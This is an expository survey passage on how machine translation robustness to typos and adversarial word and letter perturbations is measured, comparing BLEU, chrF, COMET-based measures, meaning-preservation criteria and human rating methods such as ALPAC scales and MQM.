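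Even where the translations are clearly bad, how far BLEU falls depends heavily on the system. Belinkov and Bisk built a variant of charCNN that averages the vectors of a word's letters and so ignores their order. On French, it scored 34.3 whether the words were intact or fully scrambled, while one keyboard typo per word reduced its score to 4.3. No human reader would find fully scrambled words as easy as ordinary French. Training also changes the size of the fall. The ordinary charCNN scored 1.7 on fully scrambled French, but 39.7 after Belinkov and Bisk trained it on scrambled text. The sentences were no easier for people to read, so the fall in BLEU can't be a measure of how readable the source is.

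The German version of charCNN, trained on a mixture of noise types, averaged 30.7 BLEU across clean and noisy text, not far below the 34.8 that the original system scored on clean text alone. Belinkov and Bisk considered its translation of the scrambled sentence reasonable. The translation includes Cambridge University and the first and last letter, but the text between them reads "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters". A reader who did not already know the claim would struggle to work it out from this translation.

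The harm also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues found that typos hurt language models more on mathematical problems than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At a typo rate of 70 percent, one model family's accuracy on the mathematical problems fell from about 40 to about 27 percent. On the sentence task, even a family trained mainly on English lost less than 10 percentage points at the highest noise level.

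### Misspellings that are other words

Natural noise may not be the best test of the claim about human readers, even though people made the errors. Belinkov and Bisk moved the errors from the original sentences into new ones, and some of the errors were correctly spelled words with other meanings.

Their French errors came from WiCoPaCo, a collection of changes that editors made to Wikipedia articles. Wisniewski, Max and Yvon (2010), in *Recueil et analyse d’un corpus écologique de corrections orthographiques*, used a dictionary to sort its spelling corrections. They counted 72,493 errors that were not French words and 74,100 that produced another French word, such as *pur* ("pure") for *pour* ("for").

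Most of the valid-word errors are less drastic than this example. About 93 percent are in the second half of the word, and the most common are a missing or extra final *s* or *e*, which in French often marks number or gender. Accents account for almost a third of the corrections to non-words. Wisniewski and colleagues doubt that most of these count as errors, since many concern accents on capital letters, and readers would hardly notice them. But when the list had several errors for a word, Belinkov and Bisk chose among them with equal probability, so a rare and confusing error was as likely to appear as a common and harmless one.

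One of the two German sources contained only errors that are themselves valid words. Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, collected errors that spell checkers miss and filtered out the rest, including different forms of the same word. An English example is "People with lots of honey usually live in big houses", where the writer meant "money". Zesch's German set had 200 errors, compared with roughly 3,400 in Belinkov and Bisk's whole German list, and most of the others came from language learners. But learners can also turn one word into another. Belinkov and Bisk's examples include *zieht* ("pulls") for *sieht* ("sees") and *Diene* ("serve") for *Deine* ("your").

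Zesch had checked the errors by hand and removed those whose context did not show which word was right. Inserting the same errors into other sentences removes that guarantee. In a talk about big houses, a reader can work out that "honey" should be "money", but in "She brought some honey" nothing shows that the word should be "money". A system that translates the sentence as written will lose BLEU points, and so would a human translator.

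It is unclear whether a system should correct such errors, even when it can. Anastasopoulos took essays and posts by learners of English and translated each sentence into German before and after correction. Among sentences with a single error, the two translations were identical in 22 percent of cases when the error was in a verb's inflection or its agreement with the subject, 6 percent when it was a wrong noun, and 3 percent when it was a wrong conjunction. Anastasopoulos pointed out that a sentence with a wrong noun may be perfectly fluent, and that there is a solid case against a translation system changing what it says. The output is still less adequate, but not because the system failed to process the input.

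### Measuring the change instead of the level

A system's BLEU score on noisy text depends on both its general quality and its sensitivity to noise. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) separates the two with an invented example. One system scores 40 on clean text and 38 on noisy text, while another scores 37 on both. The first system is the better choice for translating noisy text, but it is also more sensitive to noise, because its score fell by two points while the other's stayed the same.

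Several measures are designed to isolate sensitivity to noise. In the table, *x* is the clean source, *y* is the output for the clean source, *y′* is the output for the noisy source and *r* is the reference. BLEU(a, b) is the score of *a* with *b* as the reference.

| Measure | Definition | Value if noise has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROBUST | BLEU(y′, r) ÷ BLEU(y, r) | 1 |
| CONSIS | harmonic mean of BLEU(y′, y) and BLEU(y, y′) | 100 |
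| Faux-BLEU | BLEU(y′, y) | 100 |
| COMET-slope | slope of the change in COMET against the share of damaged words | 0 |
| ΔQE | QE(x, y) − QE(x, y′), where QE is a score that needs no reference | 0 |

The definitions all measure changes in the output, and each has the weaknesses of the score it is built from. None of them includes the noisy source, so they cannot measure how readable that source is.

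**ROBUST.** In Niu and colleagues' example, ROBUST is 0.95 for the first system and 1 for the second. Because it is a ratio, systems that lose different amounts of BLEU can have the same value. When they misspelled about one word in ten, the BLEU score of a standard English-German system fell from 39.7 to 29.4 and that of an English-Finnish one from 20.4 to 15.2. ROBUST is 0.74 for both, although the German output lost about ten points and the Finnish about five. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025), which describes an entry in the WMT competition, reports the relative change in BLEU under noise, which is ROBUST minus one.

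ROBUST also treats synonyms and nonsense alike, because BLEU does. Errors in the reference affect both the clean and the noisy score, but they do not necessarily cancel out. Such errors are common. *REBEAL* (2026), a test of translation metrics, found annotated errors in 31 to 87 percent of the segments in the references it examined for non-English sources.

Niu and colleagues also changed the capitalisation of half of the sentences, using all capitals, all lower case or a capital on every word. They then ignored capitalisation when calculating BLEU. The English-German system's score fell from 39.7 to 31.6, nearly as far as it did with misspellings. Few readers of English would have trouble with a sentence in lower case. This shows a large fall in BLEU on readable text more clearly than any of Belinkov and Bisk's examples, though Niu and colleagues did not test readers either.

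CONSIS compares a system's translations of the clean and noisy versions of a sentence, so it needs no reference translation. Niu and colleagues wrote that consistency is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because a good translation can take many forms. Robustness in this sense does not imply quality, since a system that mistranslates the clean sentence and repeats the mistake for the noisy one is perfectly consistent.

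Within each language pair, ROBUST and CONSIS correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, so Niu and colleagues suggested using CONSIS where no reference is available. Both measures are BLEU scores calculated from the same noisy output. The comparison also covered several noise levels, and more noise lowers both measures, which by itself produces a high correlation. The result supports using one BLEU-based measure in place of the other, but it does not show that either matches readers' judgments.

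Single sentences are more informative on this point. In Niu and colleagues' Finnish example, the system correctly translated a sentence as "It certainly seems very likely". When one letter changed, turning *tuntuu* ("seems") into *tumtuu*, the output became "It will probably darken quite probably". CONSIS rightly falls here, but it would also fall if the second output had been "That does seem quite probable", which would have been a good translation.

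Anastasopoulos devised **faux-BLEU** because collections of learners' errors have corrections but no translations. It uses the system's translation of the corrected sentence as the reference, on the assumption that it is approximately right. CONSIS is almost the same measure, but symmetrical. Faux-BLEU scores tend to be higher than ordinary BLEU scores because a system's two outputs resemble each other more than either resembles a human translation, so the two scores are not comparable.

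From the same ingredients Anastasopoulos built a noise ratio, which compares how much the outputs differ with how much the sources differ:

(100 − BLEU(y′, y)) ÷ (100 − BLEU(x′, x))

Here *x′* is the sentence before correction. Across about 218,500 sentences the ratio was around 2.5, and Anastasopoulos concluded that the system magnified the noise. However, harmless rewording also raises the ratio. If a 12-word source sentence has one typo near the middle, the BLEU score between the versions with and without the typo is 73.5, a difference of 26.5. If the system's translations of the two versions are equally good but have no run of four words in common, the difference between the outputs is 100 and the ratio is 3.8.

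**COMET-slope.** Peters and Martins damaged between 10 and 100 percent of the words and recorded how far COMET fell at each level, always giving it the clean source. They then fitted a straight line that starts at zero loss for zero noise. If *p* is the share of damaged words at each level and *d* the change in COMET, the standard formula for such a line is:

slope = Σ(p × d) ÷ Σ(p²)

The slope estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word were damaged. By this measure, older systems built for one language pair were much more sensitive than large multilingual systems and language models. However, the slope depends mostly on the results under heavy noise. With ten evenly spaced levels, the test with every word damaged has a weight of 26 percent, while the test with 10 percent of words damaged has a weight of 0.26 percent. Even 10 percent is several times the rate of misspellings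 in the Reddit posts.

COMET-slope also depends on the reference, because COMET does. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested this dependence on 6,902 translations by replacing either the source or the reference with one that did not fit. The average score with the correct source and reference was 0.88. A wrong source typically lowered it by 0.04 and a wrong reference by 0.45, even though the translation still matched its source. The slope therefore mainly measures how far the output moves from the reference, though it tolerates synonyms better than BLEU does.

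*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that COMET handled variation in vocabulary well but was less reliable when a change affected the structure or meaning of a text. Typos in the source can cause both kinds of change in the translation.

Peters and Martins proposed ΔQE for noisy text that has a clean version but no reference translation. They use COMETKiwi to score the translations of the noisy and clean versions against the clean source, then take the difference. ΔQE has an advantage over faux-BLEU because it does not depend on whether the two translations share their wording. But it depends on COMETKiwi's accuracy, and COMETKiwi agreed less well with human ratings than chrF did in both the 2025 and 2026 evaluations. ΔQE can also be zero when both translations are equally poor.

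### One test and three rankings

The choice between these measures can change which system appears more robust. Peters and Martins showed this with MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that annotators had rewritten with standard spellings. They used 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish posts, in which 7 to 9 percent of the words were non-standard. They translated both versions of each post with four systems. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained for a single language pair. NLLB is a translation system for 202 languages, Tower is an open language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. Faux-COMET works like faux-BLEU but uses COMET to compare the two outputs. These are the results for German to English:

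| System | Faux-BLEU (higher is better) | Faux-COMET (higher is better) | ΔQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 75.4 | 88.44 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 75.8 | 87.54 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 74.6 | 89.85 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 | 91.86 | 1.32 |

GPT-3.5 comes first on all three measures, but the order of the other systems changes each time. Tower is last on faux-BLEU and second on the other two. NLLB is second on faux-BLEU and last on faux-COMET. OPUS beats Tower on faux-BLEU, although its ΔQE is almost twice Tower's. In both directions between English and Spanish, NLLB again beats Tower on faux-BLEU but has a worse ΔQE. From English to German, Tower is ahead of GPT-3.5 on faux-BLEU and faux-COMET but behind it on ΔQE.

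Peters and Martins suggest that NLLB preserves the wording of its translation when the source is noisy, while Tower preserves "deeper" features. This is plausible, since faux-BLEU falls when a system expresses the same meaning in other words. But some of the differences are small, and with 583 German posts, a gap of 1.2 points in faux-BLEU could be partly due to chance. The annotators' changes may also have altered the tone of some posts, in which case good translations of the original and standardised versions should differ. Peters and Martins used only automatic scores to compare the systems, so their test cannot show whether a bilingual reader would think NLLB or Tower kept more of the German posts' meaning.

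## Meaning preservation in the source and in the output

A robustness test is fair only if the perturbed source keeps its meaning, but early tests assumed this and measured only the output. Michel and colleagues proposed measuring both. By their criterion, a perturbation reveals a fault in a translation system only if the source keeps its meaning and the output loses it.

The criterion was developed for adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for the change that most damages a system's translation. It also applies to typos, and one of the three attacks in the study produces only misspellings.

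### Source similarity, relative decrease and success

Let *s* be any score from 0 to 1 for the similarity of two texts. As before, *x* and *x′* are the clean and the perturbed source, *y* and *y′* are their translations, and *r* is the reference.

source similarity = s(x′, x)

d = (s(y, r) − s(y′, r)) ÷ s(y, r), or 0 if *y′* scores at least as well as *y*

S = s(x′, x) + d

The relative decrease, *d*, is the share of the clean score that the output loses. With BLEU as the score, it equals one minus ROBUST. Michel and colleagues divide by the clean score because some language pairs start higher than others. French to English starts higher than Czech to English, so it could lose more points without being more fragile.

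*S*, the success of the attack, is above 1 exactly when *d* is greater than 1 − s(x′, x), which means that the output has lost a larger share of its similarity than the source has. An unchanged sentence has a source similarity of 1 and a decrease of 0, so *S* is 1. *S* is also 1 if an attack removes 30 percent of the source's meaning and the output loses 30 percent too, because the system has not added to the damage. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately and using *S* only when a single number is needed.

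The threshold rests on the assumption that losing a tenth of the score in the source language is as serious as losing a tenth in the output language. It also depends entirely on the choice of *s*, which the framework leaves open. Michel and colleagues treat human judgment as the standard that automatic scores should approximate.

### Three ways to attack a sentence

All three attacks use the same search but allow different replacements. For every word in the source and every possible replacement, the program estimates how much the change would raise the chance of errors in the translation. The estimate is (*v′* − *v*) · *g*, where *v* and *v′* are the vectors for the old and new words and *g* is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vector increases the error fastest. The program makes the replacement with the highest estimate and then searches again, replacing up to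 three words in total.

| Attack | Permitted replacements | *Pourquoi* ("why") becomes | *aussi* ("this", as in "this fast") becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Any word the system knows | *construisant* ("building") | *etc* |
| Nearest neighbour | The ten words with the most similar vectors | *interrogez* ("interrogate") | *plsu*, a misspelling of *plus* ("more") |
| CharSwap | The same word with neighbouring letters swapped | *Puorquoi* | *asusi* |

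CharSwap never moves the first or last letter. Michel and colleagues chose it because a reading experiment from 1981 had found that such swaps give readers little trouble. The new spelling must be absent from the system's vocabulary, which makes the swap as hard as possible for a system that works with whole words. If the word has fewer than four letters, or if swapping doesn't produce an unknown spelling, the program inserts a second copy of the last letter instead, so *Ils* ("they") becomes *Ilss*.

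### What the raters compared

For the human ratings, Michel and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that translated from French to English. French-speaking raters compared 900 original sentences with their perturbed versions. Each attack supplied 300 pairs, with one, two and three replaced words in equal numbers. English-speaking raters compared 1,200 translations with their references. Of these translations, 900 came from perturbed sources and 300 from clean ones. Two people rated each pair independently, and if they disagreed, a third, more expert rater decided. The scale had six levels:

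| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 5 | They mean practically the same, and both are well formed |
| 4 | They mean practically the same, but some wording is unnatural |
| 3 | The main information is the same, but details differ |
| 2 | Some of the main information differs |
| 1 | They share a topic but have different meanings |
| 0 | Their meanings have nothing in common, or one sentence has no meaning |

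The ratings of French pairs measure meaning preservation, not source readability. The rater sees *asusi* next to a sentence that contains *aussi*, whereas a reader who has only the misspelled sentence must recover the word from its letters and context. A high rating therefore shows that the two sentences correspond, but someone who had never seen the original might still have struggled to understand the misspelled one. The English ratings are more suitable for testing translation because they estimate adequacy.

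The scale also doesn't make clear where a misspelled sentence belongs. Michel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they included fluency at the top and bottom of the scale partly to separate clean paraphrases from noisy ones, such as those with typos. This suggests a rating of 4 for a harmless typo. But they gave the raters no instructions about typos, so one rater could treat *asusi* as unnatural wording and another could decide the sentence had lost a word.

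### How closely the scores follow the ratings

Michel and colleagues correlated the ratings with three automatic scores: BLEU, chrF and METEOR. METEOR matches single words, and also accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases if it has the resources for the language.

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French, all | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
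| French, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, CharSwap | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| French, one word replaced | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.486 |
| French, two words replaced | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| French, three words replaced | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.560 |

chrF has the highest correlation in every row. Its lead over METEOR was statistically significant for French as a whole but not for English, where METEOR has more resources to draw on. The last three rows show that chrF does more than count replaced words, since it still follows the ratings when that number is fixed.

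The correlations are still modest. A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the French ratings. For CharSwap, the correlation of 0.383 corresponds to about 15 percent, and chrF's lead over METEOR was not significant. With 300 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.383 runs from 0.28 to 0.48, well below the 0.606 for nearest-neighbour replacements, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

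A narrow range of ratings may explain much of it. If raters gave nearly every swapped sentence a 4, there would be little variation for any score to follow. Suppose that chrF scatters equally widely around every rating, and that the ratings for CharSwap have *k* times the spread of those for nearest-neighbour replacements. The correlation then changes from *R* to *R′* according to:

R′ ÷ √(1 − R′²) = k × R ÷ √(1 − R²)

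A spread of ratings a little over half as large (*k* = 0.54) would reduce chrF's correlation from 0.606 to 0.383. The same narrowing would leave METEOR's correlation at 0.36 and BLEU's at 0.33. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.27, so the narrower spread could account for most of the drop in all three correlations. This explanation fits less well when CharSwap is compared with unconstrained replacements, because BLEU's correlation is 0.274 for both. Michel and colleagues do not report the spread of ratings for each attack, which would show whether the explanation is right.

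Even if range is the whole explanation, chrF is still a poor tool for deciding which letter changes harm readers' understanding most. This requires detecting small differences among sentences that are all more or less readable, and chrF correlates least with the ratings for such sentences.

### Two attacked sentences

Michel and colleagues give two examples of CharSwap, one that succeeds by their formula and one that fails. The first starts from the French sentence *Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès*, about people who put their money straight back into more lawsuits. The attack turned it into *Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès*. The system had translated the clean sentence as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", which was already poor, and it translated the misspelled one as only ".. de plus." Source chrF is 80.89 and the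 output lost 84.06 percent of its score, so *S* is 1.65. The formula gives a sensible result here, since the French is still easy to recognise and the translation is useless.

The second sentence, *C'était en Juillet 1969*, became *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*. Few readers of French would hesitate over the misspelled version, yet its source chrF is only 54.46. Counting punctuation but not spaces, all 21 characters match, as do 14 of the 20 pairs of adjacent characters. But each swap breaks up the longer runs around it, so only 4 of the 16 six-character runs match.

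The score is so low mainly because the sentence is short. If the sentence had 21 more undamaged characters, its chrF would be about 79, but the two typos would be no easier to read, apart from any help the extra context gave. So when CharSwap damages a fixed number of words, source chrF largely reflects how much other text surrounds them.

The measurement also goes wrong on the output side of this example. The reference is "This is from July, 1969." The system translated the clean sentence as "This was in July 1969." and the misspelled one as "This is. in 1969." The second translation loses the month, but the measured decrease is zero. When calculated by hand, chrF is 34.3 for the good translation and 35.0 for the damaged one, because matching the reference's opening "This is" raises the score slightly more than matching "July".

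*S* is therefore 0.54, and the attack counts as a clear failure. A human rater might well give the misspelled French a 4 and the damaged English a 2, because the English is missing a key piece of information. If the rater also gave the clean translation a 5, dividing the ratings by 5 would give a source similarity of 0.8, a decrease of 0.6 and a success of 1.4, which reverses the result. These ratings are hypothetical, but they follow the wording of the scale.

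### Do letter swaps deserve first place?

Michel and colleagues ran the attacks on LSTMs and on Transformers, the type of network behind most current systems, with whole words and with subword pieces, from French, German and Czech into English. They found that CharSwap was the only attack whose average success was consistently above 1. The figures for the French LSTM that used whole words are typical:

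| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in output chrF | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.3 | 25.6% | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.6 | 15.2% | 0.928 |
| CharSwap | 86.6 | 23.6% | 1.102 |

Across the 12 combinations of system and language, *S* ranges from 1.03 to 1.10 for CharSwap, from 0.91 to 0.98 for nearest-neighbour replacements and from 0.93 to 1.01 for unconstrained ones. The unconstrained attack damaged the output more than CharSwap did in every combination. CharSwap has a higher *S* only because its source chrF is 12 to 17 points higher.

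This advantage comes partly from the score itself. A swap keeps every letter of the word, while a replacement usually removes most of them, whether or not the new word means the same. In the earlier English example, the sentence with "probelm" had a chrF of 90.0, and the one with the synonym "puzzle" had 81.3. If CharSwap's source similarity for the French LSTM were 0.76 instead of 0.87, *S* would fall below 1. Michel and colleagues report that 90 percent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 have a chrF above 78, but they do not give the average human rating for each attack, so their ranking of attacks depends on chrF.

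They anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, they used METEOR, which gives a misspelled word no credit, to repeat the comparison of source similarity. CharSwap still beat nearest-neighbour replacements in French but lost to them in Czech and German, so the order depends on the choice of score in two of the three languages. This does not prove that chrF's order is wrong, because METEOR has the opposite bias.

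They also reply that chrF correlates better with the ratings than METEOR does, even for nearest-neighbour replacements. But this correlation concerns the order of sentences within one attack, while the ranking compares averages between attacks. Suppose three sentences with swapped letters score 80, 85 and 90 on a metric, three with replaced words score 60, 65 and 70, and raters give the sentences in each group 3, 4 and 5, in that order. The metric correlates perfectly with the ratings within each group, but its averages for the two groups differ by 20 points even though their average ratings are the same.

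In the same study, Michel and colleagues trained the French LSTM only on sentences with unconstrained replacements, paired with the original references, and its chrF on clean text fell from 55.7 to 53.4. With CharSwap it was 55.6. They attribute the difference to unconstrained replacements that made the reference a wrong translation, which is a good reason to avoid such replacements in training. The experiment provides little independent evidence about whether people can understand the swapped text, however, because this system replaces every unknown word with the same symbol, which discards the swapped letters.

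### Human ratings of typos, synonyms and rewrites

In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) published the kind of figure that is missing here. They mixed together a tenth of the perturbed sources from each attack and rated them blind on the same scale from 0 to 5. One attack randomly deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters, as Karpukhin and colleagues had done. Another used gradients to choose replacement words, much as Michel and colleagues had done. The third was their own program, which learned by trial and error which words to replace, while a second network stopped it when the source no longer seemed to match its translation.

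The table gives their results for an older English-German system. The first two attacks were set to change a fifth of the tokens. Character overlap is a BLEU score for letters instead of words. The last two columns show *S* calculated from these figures, first with character overlap as the source similarity and then with the human rating divided by 5.

| Change to the English source | Character overlap | Human rating | BLEU of the output | S from overlap | S from ratings |
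|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.4 | – | – |
| Random letter noise | 0.949 | 2.32 | 16.7 | 1.29 | 0.81 |
| Word replacement by gradient | 0.881 | 3.81 | 19.4 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Word replacement by trained program | 0.921 | 3.95 | 21.3 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Random noise changes the source least by character overlap, but raters judged that it harms the meaning far more than either of the other attacks. The same reversal appears for all seven systems in the study, which translated from Chinese to English and from English to German and French. The noise attack moves from first place to last, although the threshold of 1 is hard to interpret when the sum adds a human rating to a BLEU score.

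This is the best evidence that overlap in letters can seriously overstate how well misspelled text keeps its meaning. It does not show that CharSwap is equally harmful, because the random noise also included three other edits, and Zou and colleagues do not separate the effects of the four edits. They also report no instructions to raters about typos, so some raters may have marked sentences down for looking wrong.

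A single missing character can ruin the output even when the source remains clear. In one Chinese example, a headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem loses the second character of the word for "bombing", but the first character alone has the same meaning. The system translated the damaged line as "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) showed six judges an English sentence and two edited versions of it, and asked which version better preserved its meaning. The sentences came from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. One editing program replaced one to three letters with others that a language model rated very unlikely in that position. Its versions won 67 percent of their comparisons in both collections. Versions that replaced one word with a synonym won 74 percent for the abstracts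 and 64 percent for Reddit. Versions that replaced characters with similar-looking ones, such as the letter l with the digit 1, did best, winning 79 percent for the abstracts and 88 percent for Reddit.

These win rates include comparisons with two rewriting programs that often produced nonsense, so they overstate how well a wrong letter preserves meaning. They still suggest that people consider a few wrong letters about as harmless as a good synonym, whereas chrF would usually give the wrong letters a higher score.

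chrF nevertheless chose the same version as the judges in 84 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for BLEU and 77 percent for BLEURT, a neural score trained on human ratings of translations. This contest spans several kinds of edit, so it tests something that the correlations within each attack do not. It was also an easy contest. Simply counting changed characters agreed with the judges in 83 percent of cases, because the worst programs rewrote most of the sentence.

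### Making the two sides comparable

Some members of this group later applied the two-sided criterion to paraphrases in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues). They kept the threshold of 1 but allowed *d* to be negative when a perturbation improves the output. For the sentence about July 1969, *d* would be −0.02 instead of 0, which is no more accurate.

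Their more important change drops the assumption that equal losses in score are equally serious in two languages. They compared pairs of sentences with the same content in four languages. One pair, about security for an Afghan election, had a chrF of 0.61 between its two sentences in English, 0.65 in German, 0.58 in Czech and 0.13 in Chinese. To correct for such differences, they compared many random pairs of text at matching positions in translated documents and recorded the distribution of scores in each language. They then converted each score to the English score with the same rank.

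Fifty-six tests attacked one system with perturbations built for another, using human references to guide the search. The correction cut the number of apparent successes, meaning tests with average success above 1, from 31 to 16. Most of the distortion came from Chinese, where one system's output score rose from 27.9 to 42.6. Scores for German and Czech output changed by at most one point. Michel and colleagues translated between European languages, so differences in scale probably affected their results less than chrF's preference for swapped letters did.

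Some of the remaining successes are convincing even without a score. In one, a stray "'s" in a long sentence about a decision by *The Times* left the source similarity at 0.99 but turned the German output into a statement that the newspaper is an American actress. The decrease was 0.89, so *S* is 1.88.

### Learned scores and human judges

Other researchers have replaced chrF on the source side with learned scores, which do not depend on shared letters. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) mostly used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors that a program can compare. They left out CharSwap because they considered misspellings too easy to detect. In one test on an English-French system, they applied BLEURT to both sides. The output score fell from 0.73 to 0.32, a relative decrease of 0.56, and source similarity was 0.64, which makes *S*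 1.20. The sentence encoder gave the same source sentences a similarity of 0.85, which would make *S* 1.41. The choice of learned score therefore matters about as much as the choice between chrF and METEOR.

Learned scores can also overlook a changed fact. One perturbation turns "The most eager is Oregon" into "The most eager is Quebec". The two names appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close, but a correct translation of the new sentence no longer matches the reference. The system also made a real error by leaving "the most eager" out of the French output.

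Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by translating the French output back into English and comparing it with the input sentence, whether clean or perturbed. This method does not penalise a system for translating "Quebec" correctly. Average similarity was 0.81 for clean sentences and 0.73 for perturbed ones. This fall of 0.08 is much smaller than the fall of 0.41 in the score against the reference, but the two are not fully comparable because the back-translation can repair or add errors.

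*Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses six scores to compare the similarity of the original and attacked sources with the similarity of their translations. On a paraphrase similarity measure, the differences for the best attack settings were −0.01, 0.00 and 0.06, so by that measure the translations changed hardly more than the sources did.

Researchers still use BLEU and chrF, even though learned scores are available. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tests Baidu, Ali and Google Translate and measures damage to the output by the relative decrease in each score, which reached 0.64 for BLEU and 0.62 for chrF. It reports the similarity of the source separately, at up to 0.881.

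Human judgments can contradict automatic scores. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers. The attack did well on automatic measures, but people judged that only 7 percent of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The human check covered only one of the datasets, and the attack replaced and removed whole words, so the percentages do not carry over to typos.

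The most recent study with human ratings of translations does not use the outdated reference. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder to translate. During training, a rewrite earned credit for preserving meaning if the vectors of the old and new sentences had a similarity of at least 0.70. Higher similarity earned nothing extra, because an earlier version that rewarded it had led the model to change very little.

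Ten native German speakers with advanced English then rated, from 1 to 100, how accurately each German translation reflected its English source. They compared translations of rewrites with the rewritten sentence. Translations of the originals averaged 56.5, and translations of the rewrites averaged 41.3. Ratings of the English itself fell by only 2.6 points for grammar and by 7.1 for naturalness.

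Under this design, a change of meaning in the source does not automatically count against the system. The rewrites did not always keep the original meaning. In one, the accusation that a celebrity was trying to "flog poshness to the little people" became the different accusation of "slumming it with the common folk". The raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept their meaning, so the study measures the translation's adequacy to the rewritten sentence but not meaning preservation in the source.

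The same design would be harder to apply to misspelled text. The rewrites were mostly fluent English, and a rater could take them as written. A translation of misspelled text should reflect what the writer meant to type, so raters who saw only the misspelled sentence would have to work out the intended words before judging the output.

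## How human understanding of a translation is measured

Whether a translation counts as understood depends on what the judge sees and what the researcher asks. Suppose a German leaflet should read *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen ein* ("Do not take the tablets before eating"), but the typist writes *nciht* for *nicht* ("not"). The translation system skips the unknown word and produces "Take the tablets before eating". A judge who sees only the English will find this clear, but one who also sees the German will call it dangerous.

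### Ratings of intelligibility and fidelity

*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes one of the oldest experiments, in which John B. Carroll kept these two judgments apart with unusual care. He ran it for the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a US government panel, using three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought.

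Raters first judged the intelligibility of each English sentence without seeing the original, on a scale from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). At 5, a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. The raters then saw the original, or a careful English translation of it, and rated how much it added to what they had understood. Higher ratings on this "informativeness" scale meant lower fidelity, from 1 if the original added nothing to 9 if it completely changed or reversed the meaning.

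Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and another 18 could read scientific Russian. Each rated 144 sentences and never saw two translations of the same sentence, because a good version would have made a bad one easier to follow. The students' average intelligibility ratings were between 7.36 and 8.30 for the human translations and between 4.73 and 5.72 for the machine translations. With few exceptions, the sentences they rated higher for intelligibility were rated lower for informativeness.

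That close agreement may not hold today. Machine translations of the 1960s usually damaged grammar and meaning together, but Peters and Martins found that noise made some newer systems less accurate while their output stayed fluent. A fluent mistranslation such as "Take the tablets before eating" would get 9 on both scales, which is the best rating for intelligibility and the worst for fidelity.

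ALPAC gave more weight to the students' ratings than to those of the readers who knew Russian, who found the translations slightly more intelligible but spent longer on them. Knowing the source language apparently made them work harder to find a meaning, which is a good reason to test intelligibility on people who don't know it.

Later evaluations rated translations for adequacy and fluency. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) describe how an evaluation programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a comprehension test and a fidelity panel in 1992 and switched to adequacy and fluency in 1993. The tablets sentence is hard to rate for adequacy. It has the right action, object and time, so a rater who counts pieces of information could give it a middling mark.

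In direct assessment, which WMT adopted as an official method in the 2010s, raters give a translation a single score, typically out of 100 and usually for adequacy. The method is quick, but the score alone does not show whether a rater disliked the wording or found a false statement.

### Marking the errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in the output and give its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) made the method prominent with a large study of ten sets of translations, some of them human, in each of two language pairs. The usual formula adds 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so lower totals are better. The tablets sentence, with one major error, gets 5 points and therefore rates better than a clumsy but correct translation with six minor errors, which gets 6.

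Since MQM records error types, researchers can total accuracy errors separately from fluency errors. In a simpler variant, Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark only where the errors are and how severe they are, then choose an overall score.

### Questions and gaps

Testing people on a translation is a more direct way to find out whether they understand it. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (Forcada, Scarton and colleagues, 2018) used 36 German documents, each translated into English by four systems and by a professional. Thirty English speakers each read six documents, without the German, and answered three to five questions on each. A complete and correct answer earned one mark, and a partly correct answer earned between a quarter and three quarters.

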